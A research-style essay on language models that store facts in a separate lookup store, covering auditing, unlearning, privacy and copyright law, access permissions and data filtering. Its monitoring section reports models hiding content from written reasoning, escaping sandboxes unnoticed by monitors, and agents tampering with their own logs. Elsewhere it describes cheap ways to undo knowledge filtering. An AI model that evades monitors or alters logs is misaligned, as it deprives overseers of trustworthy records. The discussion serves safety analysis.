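Disconnecting the store could also make the weights seem to hold fewer facts than they do. In training, a lookup usually came between "was born on" and the date, so the model got little practice at writing a date without a lookup. Calderon and colleagues found that much larger models had stored many facts they could not recall directly. A stricter test would briefly train both models to answer without lookups on one set of facts, then compare them on another.

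A larger model would also give a clearer result, because its twin would answer more questions correctly. Suppose researchers trained a lookup model with 1.7 billion weights and its twin scored 45 on TriviaQA. If the lookup model scored 10 with its store disconnected, that would be strong evidence that most of its facts were in the store. If it scored 35, an auditor would have to examine its weights almost as carefully as those of an ordinary model.

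### Readable and unreadable queries

Feldman and colleagues write that separating out knowledge would help with monitoring and auditing if the ways a model uses it "remain legible". Their own model meets this condition only in part, because its queries are hidden states that nobody can read. The version that writes its queries as English questions shows what readable queries cost in their design:

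| Test | Ordinary twin | Written questions | Hidden-state queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.9 | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 7.5 | 21.7 |
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 15.4 | 36.9 |
| T-REx | 50.5 | 38.5 | 54.5 |
| Biographies | 11.9 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

On TriviaQA and T-REx, the version with written questions did worse than the twin, which had no store. Readable queries don't always lower scores this much. KARLA's queries are readable too, and its models scored about 80 on PopQA, although they had more help.

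The query matters most when a search finds no match. The log then holds the 960 numbers of the hidden state and no text, so the auditor can tell that the model searched for a fact but not which one. With the 2025 design, the auditor could read that the model had searched for, say, the director of *The Photo*.

An auditor might be able to translate the numbers into words. Training pulled these hidden states toward the vectors of the annotators' questions, so software could list the questions closest to a given query. For *The Photo*, these might be questions about cinematographers. The translation would be approximate, because the hidden state also reflects the rest of the text the model has read.

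### Too many entries to read

The larger of Feldman and colleagues' two stores has 2.2 billion entries. At five seconds each, one person would need about 350 years to read them without a break, so auditors can only sample them or have software read them.

A sample is good for measuring common faults. From their check of 790 annotations, Feldman and colleagues could estimate that 89 percent marked a real fact that was not a duplicate, with a margin of about 4 points either way. Rare faults are much harder to find. If a fraction p of the entries is bad, the chance that a random sample of n entries includes at least one of them is

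1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent when n is about 3/p. If 1,000 entries out of 2.2 billion were dangerously wrong, the auditor would need a sample of about 6.6 million, or a year of uninterrupted reading.

Searching works better when the auditor knows what to look for. But searching the entries for a particular person's name would miss those like "Québec" that don't name their subject. To find them, the auditor would also have to search the source documents or the annotators' questions.

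People can also change entries after training, by mistake or on purpose. This makes a store easy to correct, but an audit holds only for the version the auditor examined. An operator would need to record who changed which entry and when, and keep old versions, so that an investigator could see what the store contained when the model gave a wrong answer. With a fixed set of weights, an auditor can at least confirm that every copy is identical.

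### Lookups as a record for monitors

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight of AI systems into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The report is from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the institute calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

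Monitors today are often AI models that review another model's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

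According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving chosen content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

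In another experiment, models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos refused to try. The researchers used a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

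OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will become less useful to monitors as models improve. It finds that models that predict text better after their initial training can reason better without writing. Training with lookups also improves text prediction, but partly by supplying the facts, so the improvement may not bring better unwritten reasoning.

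Lookups could replace some of the evidence that monitors are losing because capable models can often answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can sometimes combine four or five stored facts without writing anything. A reasoning core doesn't hold specific facts in its weights, so it would have to look each one up, and a monitor could read every result.

An auditor can use the lookup log to check only the parts of a task that need specific facts. A hard mathematics problem may need none, so the log would be almost empty and the model's reasoning would be hidden. Even a full log doesn't record how the model combined the facts. It also omits any knowledge left in the model's weights, which the model can use without a lookup.

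A lookup is an action, and the sandbox results show that a monitor can miss trouble in a record of actions. The software that records lookups would also have to run where the model can't change it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs.

Co-LMLM has not yet been trained to carry out long tasks, so it is unknown how much a monitor could learn from its lookups during them. The monitor would probably learn more from a design with written queries, which it could compare with the model's assigned task.

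## Removing knowledge by deleting entries

An auditor who finds a private birth date in a store can delete the entry, and the model can no longer look it up. An ordinary model holds facts in its weights, so it has no entry to delete. The surest way to remove a fact from the weights is to repeat the whole training run without the text that contained it, which would have to be done for every request. Researchers have therefore looked for unlearning methods that take less compute and should leave a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the text.

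### Why training a model to forget works badly

The simplest way to remove a fact from a model's weights is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the text, and gradient ascent raises it. Suppose the unwanted sentence is "Ada Lund was born in Uppsala", about an invented woman. Raising its loss changes every weight that helped predict it, including those that supply the grammar of "was born in" and those that connect Uppsala with Sweden. The loss also has no upper limit, so too much of this training can ruin the model's writing. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes smaller changes as the text becomes less probable, but it still changes weights that other text needs.

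Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether a network keeps memorized text apart from its general language ability. They trained a small model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 more repeated 128 times so the model would memorize them. In a second version, they added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) that held the memorized text, and switched them off.

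The better of their two methods removed the random strings with little damage but worked poorly on the ordinary stories. A story about a lost dog uses the same words and grammar as thousands of others, while a random string has nothing in common with other text. Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a much simplified network, that training tends to store text like the stories in the features it already uses for general language. Private facts and song lyrics are also ordinary language, so they are harder to remove than random strings.

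In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used gradient ascent and NPO to make a model with 1 billion weights, trained on Wikipedia, forget single articles. The model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as it lost facts from the chosen one.

They also found that NPO can hide knowledge without erasing it. They used NPO to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, then trained it on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. Ten training steps were enough to undo the unlearning. Earlier work they cite found supposedly forgotten information in a model's middle layers, and that storing the weights with fewer bits can bring it back. Unlearning may change the weights so little that rounding cancels the change.

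### Deleting 10 invented authors

The Cornell groups tested deletion on TOFU, a set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, which they had also used to test the masked loss. In the version they chose, the model must forget 5 percent of the set (10 authors, 200 questions) and keep the rest.

TOFU compares the model with a second one trained only on the other 190 authors. A statistical test checks whether the two behave differently on questions about the 10 forgotten authors, and the unlearning counts as successful if the p-value is above 0.05, meaning the test found no significant difference. A separate score measures general usefulness on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and facts about the world. It combines the wording of the model's answers, the probability the model gives to correct answers, and how that compares with the probability it gives to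 wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 1 billion weights. They briefly trained it on annotated Wikipedia passages to teach it to make lookups, then trained it on the annotated TOFU answers. To make it forget the 10 authors, they deleted those authors' entries from the store and did no further training. The model passed the test without becoming less useful. NPO reduced usefulness, and the other training-based methods either failed to make the model forget or damaged it badly. Feldman and colleagues repeated the test with Co-LMLM, which also passed without losing usefulness. In their comparison, NPO made an ordinary model of the same size much worse at answering questions about the authors it was supposed to remember.

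These results show that deletion works when the fact is only in the store, but TOFU makes that condition easy to meet. The model saw the invented facts only in training with the masked loss, so its weights stored little about them. TOFU's fictional authors also appear nowhere else, so the researchers knew exactly which entries to delete.

Real facts are harder on both counts. Llama still stored them from its original training, and even Co-LMLM kept about half of the usual trivia knowledge in its weights.

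The test for success is also fairly weak, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference with 200 questions. Zhao and colleagues point out that the probability-based scores for their method are not directly comparable with those for the other methods, because the scores were calculated on different text.

A harder test would remove knowledge about real people. Researchers could train one lookup model on all of Wikipedia and another on everything except the text about 100 people, delete those people's entries from the first model's store, and compare the two models. Neither group reports such a test.

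### What is left after a deletion

When Co-LMLM finds no matching entry, it continues from its weights, so it can still output any knowledge left there. Other entries in the store may also contain the deleted fact. Feldman and colleagues' software creates an entry for every span that the annotators mark, so a fact that appears in 50 articles can have 50 entries. Napoleon's birth date might be stored as "15 August 1769", "August 15, 1769" and "1769", and these entries might not contain his name. Searching the store for "1769" would also return entries about other events that year.

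A better method would be to search the store as the model does. The operator could ask the model the question in many ways, list the entries closest to each query, and delete those that answer it. The operator would still have to choose a cutoff for closeness. A strict cutoff would miss some copies, and a loose one would include other people's birthdays, so someone would have to check the results by hand.

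In the 2025 store, the same date could appear under both "Birth Date" and "Date of Birth", so deleting one entry could leave the other. Approximate matching could also cause the model to give a false answer after a correct fact is deleted. After the operator deletes Napoleon's birth date, the closest remaining entry might be his son's. If it scored above the threshold of 0.6, the software would return the son's birthday instead of "unknown", and the model would present it as Napoleon's.

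A model may also be able to work out a deleted fact from the entries that remain. Suppose Clara Weiss, an invented chess player, asks an operator to remove her date of birth, and the operator finds and deletes every entry that states it. Four other entries remain:

| Remaining entry | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Clara Weiss won a youth tournament on 10 May 2003, aged 14 | She was born between 11 May 1988 and 10 May 1989 |
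| She celebrated her 30th birthday in 2018 | She was born in 1988 |
| Jonas Weiss is her twin brother | They almost certainly have the same birthday |
| Jonas Weiss was born on 2 September 1988 | So was she, almost certainly |

The first two entries reveal the year of Clara's birth and narrow the date to 235 days, and the last two give the day. None of the four contains the deleted date itself, so a search for it might miss them all. To prevent the inference, the operator would have to delete either the fact that she has a twin or her twin brother's birthday, which he may want to keep public.

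A model asked for Clara's birthday would have to think of looking for a twin and then look up his date of birth. The small models tested so far are bad at questions like this. A core that reasoned as well as its proponents hope would be better at them, and so better at recovering deleted facts.

Ghosal and colleagues found real facts of this kind in Wikipedia. They took facts that appeared in only one article, then trained a model without that article. The model still favored the right answer for some of them, which they call inferred facts. Some may just be good guesses, because the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. A model might do that for a person's birthplace by recognizing a Polish surname. Even a method that removed an article perfectly would not stop the model from favoring the right answers for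 these facts.

### Models with parts that can be switched off

Another approach keeps knowledge in the weights but trains the model so that chosen parts can be switched off later. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) first tried the obvious version, letting the repeated stories change only a reserved group of neurons and all other text change the rest. This failed in two ways. The main neurons never learned from the repeated stories, so they learned less about language. They also came to rely on the reserved neurons, so switching those off made the model worse at predicting new stories.

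An alternative divides the neurons into a shared group, which is active for every text, and a pool of "sinks". Each text's identifier determines which sinks are active while the model reads it. Every text changes the shared neurons and partly overwrites what they learned from earlier texts. A text's sinks are active for far fewer other texts, so they keep what they learn. Once the sinks can predict the text, its loss is low, and training does little to make the shared neurons memorize it. Lookup training keeps dates out of the weights in much the same way.

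In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorized stories and on new ones. The models predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models did. However, much of the memorized text could still have been in the shared neurons.

The 2026 version, which Ghosal and colleagues call NULLs, for "natively unlearnable" models, can remove individual Wikipedia articles. Each layer of their billion-weight model has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. A random number generator uses an article's title to select 100 of the sinks, so each of about 6 million articles has its own combination. To remove an article, the software replaces its combination with that of the most similar article.

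The model then lost the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also stated. On both kinds of fact, it closely matched a model trained without the article. The researchers also tested the seven Harry Potter books, treating them as one source. Given the opening sentence of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the books' sinks on and about a city council meeting with those sinks off. With the sinks off, it was no easier to trick into reciting the books than a model never trained on them, and further training on part of the books did not bring the rest back any faster.

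These results depend on keeping the sinks switched off. The experiments did not change the weights, so the books were still in them. Anyone with a copy of the model and a source's identifier could work out its combination of sinks and turn them on again. The researchers suggest setting the sinks permanently to zero, but with 6 million articles and 100 sinks each, about 75,000 articles share each sink. Erasing one article would zero 1.25 percent of the sinks, and erasing 80 would zero about 63 percent, because 0.9875⁸⁰ is about 0.37. Permanent removal could therefore handle only a few requests before the model lost much of its other knowledge.

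The developer also has to decide before training what counts as one source. If the sources are articles, an operator can remove a whole biography but cannot remove just one sentence of it, or everything that thousands of articles say about a person. With a store, an operator can delete a single entry, all entries from one document, or all entries that answer a given question. Ghosal and colleagues have not shown how to turn a model trained this way into an assistant without mixing its sources again.

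The study found no loss of general ability. The lookup model averaged 56.0 on four tests, against 55.5 for an ordinary model. But the two models scored only 53.0 and 51.0 on one two-choice test, where guessing would give 50, so they had little general ability to lose.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies in certain cases, such as when the organization no longer needs the data, relied on consent that the person has withdrawn, or processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims. Under Article 12, the organization normally has a month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

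Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A store entry that contains only "2 September 1988" could qualify if it links to an article about Clara Weiss, who was born on that date. The regulation dates from 2016 and does not mention model weights, so it leaves open whether weights that can reproduce her birth date also contain her personal data. If they do, the operator of an ordinary model would have to retrain it or rely on unlearning methods that may only hide the fact. With a store, the operator could at least delete the entries within the GDPR's usual one-month deadline.

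Erasure can conflict with auditing. Investigators need old versions of the store, which still contain the deleted entries, and logs of past lookups may contain them too. An operator would have to erase the data there as well, or show that one of the exceptions applies.

A German court has already applied copyright law to text memorized in a model's weights. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favor. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that a model makes a copy when it memorizes lyrics and another when it outputs them. An exception for text and data mining allowed OpenAI to copy lyrics while preparing its training data,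 but did not cover the training itself.

According to PwC's *LG München*, the court established that the lyrics were in the weights by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output. The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The companies have to stop the infringement, provide information and pay damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court rejected a further claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people.

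The ruling is not final. A legal tracker's entry on the case, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists it as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. According to the entry, the order also forbids OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

The same court has since taken a similar view of Suno, a company whose AI generates music. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported in July that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared memorization in a model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also keep an imperfect copy of the original. This contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

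If the Munich court's view survives the appeal, a filter that stops a chatbot from printing lyrics would not be enough, because the copy in the weights would remain. Moving the lyrics to a store would let the operator find and delete them, but it would not make keeping them legal, since the store would hold a plain copy.

However, lookup training as the Cornell groups designed it would not keep lyrics out of the weights. Their annotators mark only short facts, so the model would train on the verses in the usual way. Deleting every entry taken from a page of lyrics would not remove any verses the model had memorized.

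Sinks suit lyrics better because they can hold any text, not just facts. But a famous song appears on many websites, and if each page had its own identifier, training could reinforce the words in the shared neurons. In the 2025 experiments, sinks still worked when up to 10 percent of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but worked much worse at 50 percent. A developer would therefore have to find nearly all the copies of a song before training and give them the same identifier.

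## Controlling access to knowledge through the store

Deleting an entry from a store removes the fact for every user. To withhold it from only some users, an operator could keep the entry and control who can look it up. The same core could then serve users with different access rights. A hospital could open each patient's records to the staff who treat that patient, a publisher could open its textbooks to subscribers, and a laboratory could open papers on dangerous viruses to researchers it has vetted.

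O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep Ignorance* that a company could let its model search a database of dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons, only when a trusted user is asking.

### How permissions on entries would work

Each entry would need a label stating who may read it. These are possible labels for three entries about an invented patient, Maria Holm:

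| Entry | Her surgeon | Her psychiatrist | Billing clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | yes | yes | no |
| Had therapy for depression in 2019 | no | yes | no |
| Owes 240 euros for a scan | no | no | yes |

When the surgeon signs in, the hospital's software records their role. When the core starts a lookup, the software searches only the entries that a surgeon may read and inserts the closest match. The software applies the access rules, so the core doesn't need to contain them. The core never receives the therapy entry, so the surgeon can't extract it with a clever question.

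The software has to check permissions before it picks the closest match. If it searched everything first, the closest match to the surgeon's question might be the therapy entry. The software would then discard that entry and return nothing, even if the next-closest entry held the answer.

It is harder to decide what the software should return when the user isn't allowed to see the answer. If it returns "Access denied", the clerk can infer that Holm has a record worth hiding. "Unknown" avoids this, but a surgeon who sees it might conclude that Holm takes no medication. Co-LMLM, which continues from its weights after a failed search, might invent an answer, which in a hospital would be worse than either message.

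Labels on single entries also can't stop a user from combining entries. A surgeon needs to know which drugs Holm takes, and a prescription for an antidepressant reveals much of what is in the therapy entry. Text that the core writes can leak restricted information too. If the psychiatrist asks for a summary and files it in the general record, the summary needs the same label as the entries it was based on.

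### Why an ordinary model can't do this

In an ordinary model, every user's question runs through the same weights, and the facts in them aren't labeled. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) says it is nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability without making the model worse. A developer can train the model to withhold facts a user isn't allowed to see, but the model still contains those facts and sometimes misjudges requests. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), models that both wrote answers and enforced permissions were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than separate programs that only judged permissions, and they tended to be too strict.

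*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a way to make such training harder to bypass. The method trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker, which the company's server writes at the start of the reply. If a user pastes the marker into a question, the model refuses. The hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, though, and the paper acknowledges the risk if someone gets around the marker.

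Operators of an ordinary model with retrieval can set permissions on its documents. According to *Permit* (2026), they often filter the retrieved documents or black out sensitive fields in the answer. These controls protect a hospital's records as long as nobody has trained the model on them, but they don't restrict access to hazardous biology that the model learned from the web.

A core has the same weakness if its training text included the restricted material. Co-LMLM's weights still held about half the usual trivia knowledge, so masking the loss would not be enough to protect medical records. The hospital would have to keep its records out of the core's training text and add them only to the store.

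### SILO

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, tried to limit the legal risk of using copyrighted and private material. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights only on text that anyone may use, and put riskier text in a store that the models consulted only while answering. The main version trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. Code made up 59 percent of its training data and legal documents 27 percent.

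SILO's store holds an entry for every token of the restricted text, not just for marked facts. Each entry pairs a token with the model's internal state just before it. As the model writes, the software finds the stored states closest to the current one and turns the tokens that followed them into a second set of probabilities. It then blends the two sets:

p = λ · p(model) + (1 − λ) · p(store).

Suppose λ is 0.7, the model gives the right name a probability of 1 percent, and the store gives it 80 percent. The blended probability is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.80, or about 25 percent.

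Min and colleagues measured perplexity, for which lower is better, on eight kinds of text that the training data covered poorly. They compared SILO with Pythia, an ordinary model of about the same size trained mostly on riskier text.

| Text | SILO without its store | SILO with its store | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
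| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Mostly copyrighted books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

The store closed about 90 percent of the gap with Pythia, while the more familiar method of placing a retrieved passage in the context closed only 27 percent. The clinical notes result is encouraging for the hospital example, but the test conditions were favorable. Each kind of text had its own store, built from the same collection as the test text, and Pythia also improved when it had a store.

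Most of the remaining gap came from SILO's weights, not from the search. SILO was trained mainly on code and court records, so it had not learned enough about other kinds of writing. A core's training text therefore has to be broad, even if the core gets its facts from elsewhere.

SILO did not test giving different users access to different texts, but its design allows this, since an operator could connect a different store for each user. The operator would still need the right to keep the texts. Min and colleagues expect a store to strengthen a defense under American copyright law, but not to remove the legal risk.

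### FlexOlmo and its successors

Some owners won't hand over their texts, even for use in a store. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model designed for hospitals, financial firms and others whose data can't leave their own computers. Each owner trains a separate part of the model locally and contributes only the weights.

FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. The developers train a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies the public model's feed-forward layers and trains this copy, called an expert, on 50 billion tokens of private text. The public model stays fixed during this training, so all the experts are trained to work with the same model. Each expert has a vector that summarizes its owner's documents, and the combined model uses these vectors to select the experts that process each token.

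The full model has a public expert and seven others, with 37 billion weights in total, and uses four experts at a time. Across 31 tests, it averaged 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Its mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5. A smaller version with four experts averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the combined data averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

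An owner can withdraw by having the operator remove the owner's expert, which requires no further training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. However, the seven data sets were stand-ins for private data, and included code, Reddit posts and academic papers. Withdrawal also depends on the operator, because an owner who has handed over an expert's weights can't recall the copies.

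Shi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could extract an owner's text from the shared weights. They prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents. Its continuation closely matched the original for 0.7 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent for a public model not trained on the data. The researchers advise owners of sensitive data to use a training method with formal privacy guarantees. *MetaMoE* (2026) identifies another leak in the vector that describes an expert, which starts as an average over the owner's private documents. It proposes mixing in public data to hide that average.

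Other successors to FlexOlmo have tried to improve how it combines experts. *DistMoE* (2026) found that FlexOlmo's method of choosing experts falls short when the model has to choose among all subjects. *FlexMoRE* (2026) lets owners contribute compressed experts alongside full-size ones.

FlexOlmo's permissions cover a whole data set at a time. A hospital couldn't use an expert to let the surgeon see Holm's allergy but not her therapy, because both would be in the same weights.

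In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to hazardous subjects. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the model for each restricted subject. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only half the time. The operator then switches on the modules that a user is allowed to use.

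One training run did about as well as five runs that each left out different subjects. Users could also combine several modules without loss, although the model had never trained that way. The labels don't have to be complete. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the training text, a model with a module switched off predicted text on the missing subject about as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. When they instead filtered out the labeled text, the model did about as well as an ordinary one 85 percent of the way through.

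Sixty percent is still a lot of knowledge, or at least of skill at predicting such text. The gap grew with size in models of up to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether the separation would remain after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

### What filtering removes, and for how long

Advocates of access control hope that a model without hazardous facts would be safe for anyone to use. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public test of whether such facts can be kept out of a model. They removed biology related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. A simple filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list compiled from 24,453 papers. The strictest version removed 8.4 percent of the main training documents, many of them harmless.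 The models trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the original questions right, so they removed questions whose answers models could guess without reading the question. When the models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and other school subjects.

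O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the knowledge back in. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of biology papers.

The filter offers limited protection. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing it would cost less than $100 in computing. Their own models predict protein sequences instead of text. After removing viral proteins from the training data, they could restore the lost ability for at most about $80, even in a model with 3 billion weights.

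Both estimates assume that the attacker already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering single words works better than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They replaced medical words with a placeholder and left them out of the loss. A model with 1.8 billion weights then scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its scores on subjects far from medicine did not fall noticeably.

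In another version, the words stayed visible and were only excluded from the loss, which is closer to lookup training. This version needed about 3 times as much medical text to recover as a model that had undergone unlearning after training, and the version with placeholders needed about 13 times as much. Lookup training may therefore give weaker protection against retraining than removing the words altogether.

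*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting medical documents. A model with a billion weights then needed further training on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training. These figures aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, which doesn't help it answer questions about them.

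### When the missing facts are in the context

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the filtered models with the missing information in their context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on the questions when given the abstracts.

Someone who has the relevant paper can therefore get around the filter by putting the paper in the context, at least for questions about what the paper states. They don't need 305 million tokens of training to undo the filter.

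The test shows less about harder tasks, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a nonexpert could easily answer from the abstract. They also point out that a model with a search tool probably adds little danger, since a person could use the same tool. That is reasonable for a model that only reads, but the core that proponents hope for would also choose which papers to read, combine their results and work out why an experiment had failed. Filtering its training text would not remove those skills, so what it could help someone do would depend mostly on the documents it could reach.

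Control would then shift to those documents. A company that runs a core on its own servers can decide what its store contains, switch off web search, or block certain sites. It has much less control over documents that users supply, though it can have another program scan and reject them.

Each of these checks requires someone to decide which text is dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that filtering training data is expensive and error-prone, partly because whether a text is harmful depends on context. Labeling 2.2 billion store entries would raise the same problems, although an operator can correct a wrong label without retraining the model.

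A developer can also make the model worse at using hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of such text. The model then failed their questions even with the relevant abstract in its context. But none of their defenses withstood further training combined with the abstracts. This method also conflicts with giving everyone the same core, because vetted researchers need one that can use papers on dangerous viruses.

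### Releasing the core

Permissions work only if users can't get around the software that enforces them. If a developer publishes a core's weights, anyone can run it without the permission checks and attach another store. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users of published weights can easily disable any outside filter, and that the developer can neither monitor them nor recall the model. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model ran on its own servers. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published.

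Publishing a core would still reveal less than publishing an ordinary model, because the store could stay private. This helps little if the facts are on the public web, where a user can quickly collect them. Unpublished laboratory results or a hospital's records would stay protected, since the core never held them.

### Who owns the store

Casper and colleagues count decentralization of power among the main benefits of open weights, and small cores could decentralize it further. The 360-million-weight Co-LMLM and the search keys of its Wikipedia store would fit on a home computer. Someone running them there would not depend on a large AI company's servers, and nobody could see what they looked up.

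Wikipedia is free, but many medical journals, law reports and newspaper archives belong to publishers. If cores became the usual way to use AI, whoever controlled the best stores could decide what most people's models could look up, and at what price. Owners of texts might welcome this, since they could charge for access or withdraw their work, which is difficult once a model has trained on it.

A store that is easy to correct is also easy to censor. A government that wanted a massacre forgotten would have trouble removing it from the weights of an ordinary model, and could not reach the copies that people had already downloaded. With a central store, it could order the owner to delete the entries about the massacre, and every user's model would lose them the same day. The log that helps an auditor trace an answer would also show the owner, and any government that could demand the log, what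 each person had asked.

People could guard against this by keeping public copies of stores and comparing them, or by connecting a core to several stores with different owners. How easy it is to connect another store depends on the core's design. The 2025 lookup-trained models write their queries in words, so another store could replace the first. Anyone who wants to build a store for Co-LMLM needs the model's weights to compute the keys. A company that kept the weights private could therefore decide which libraries, hospitals or newspapers its core could search.
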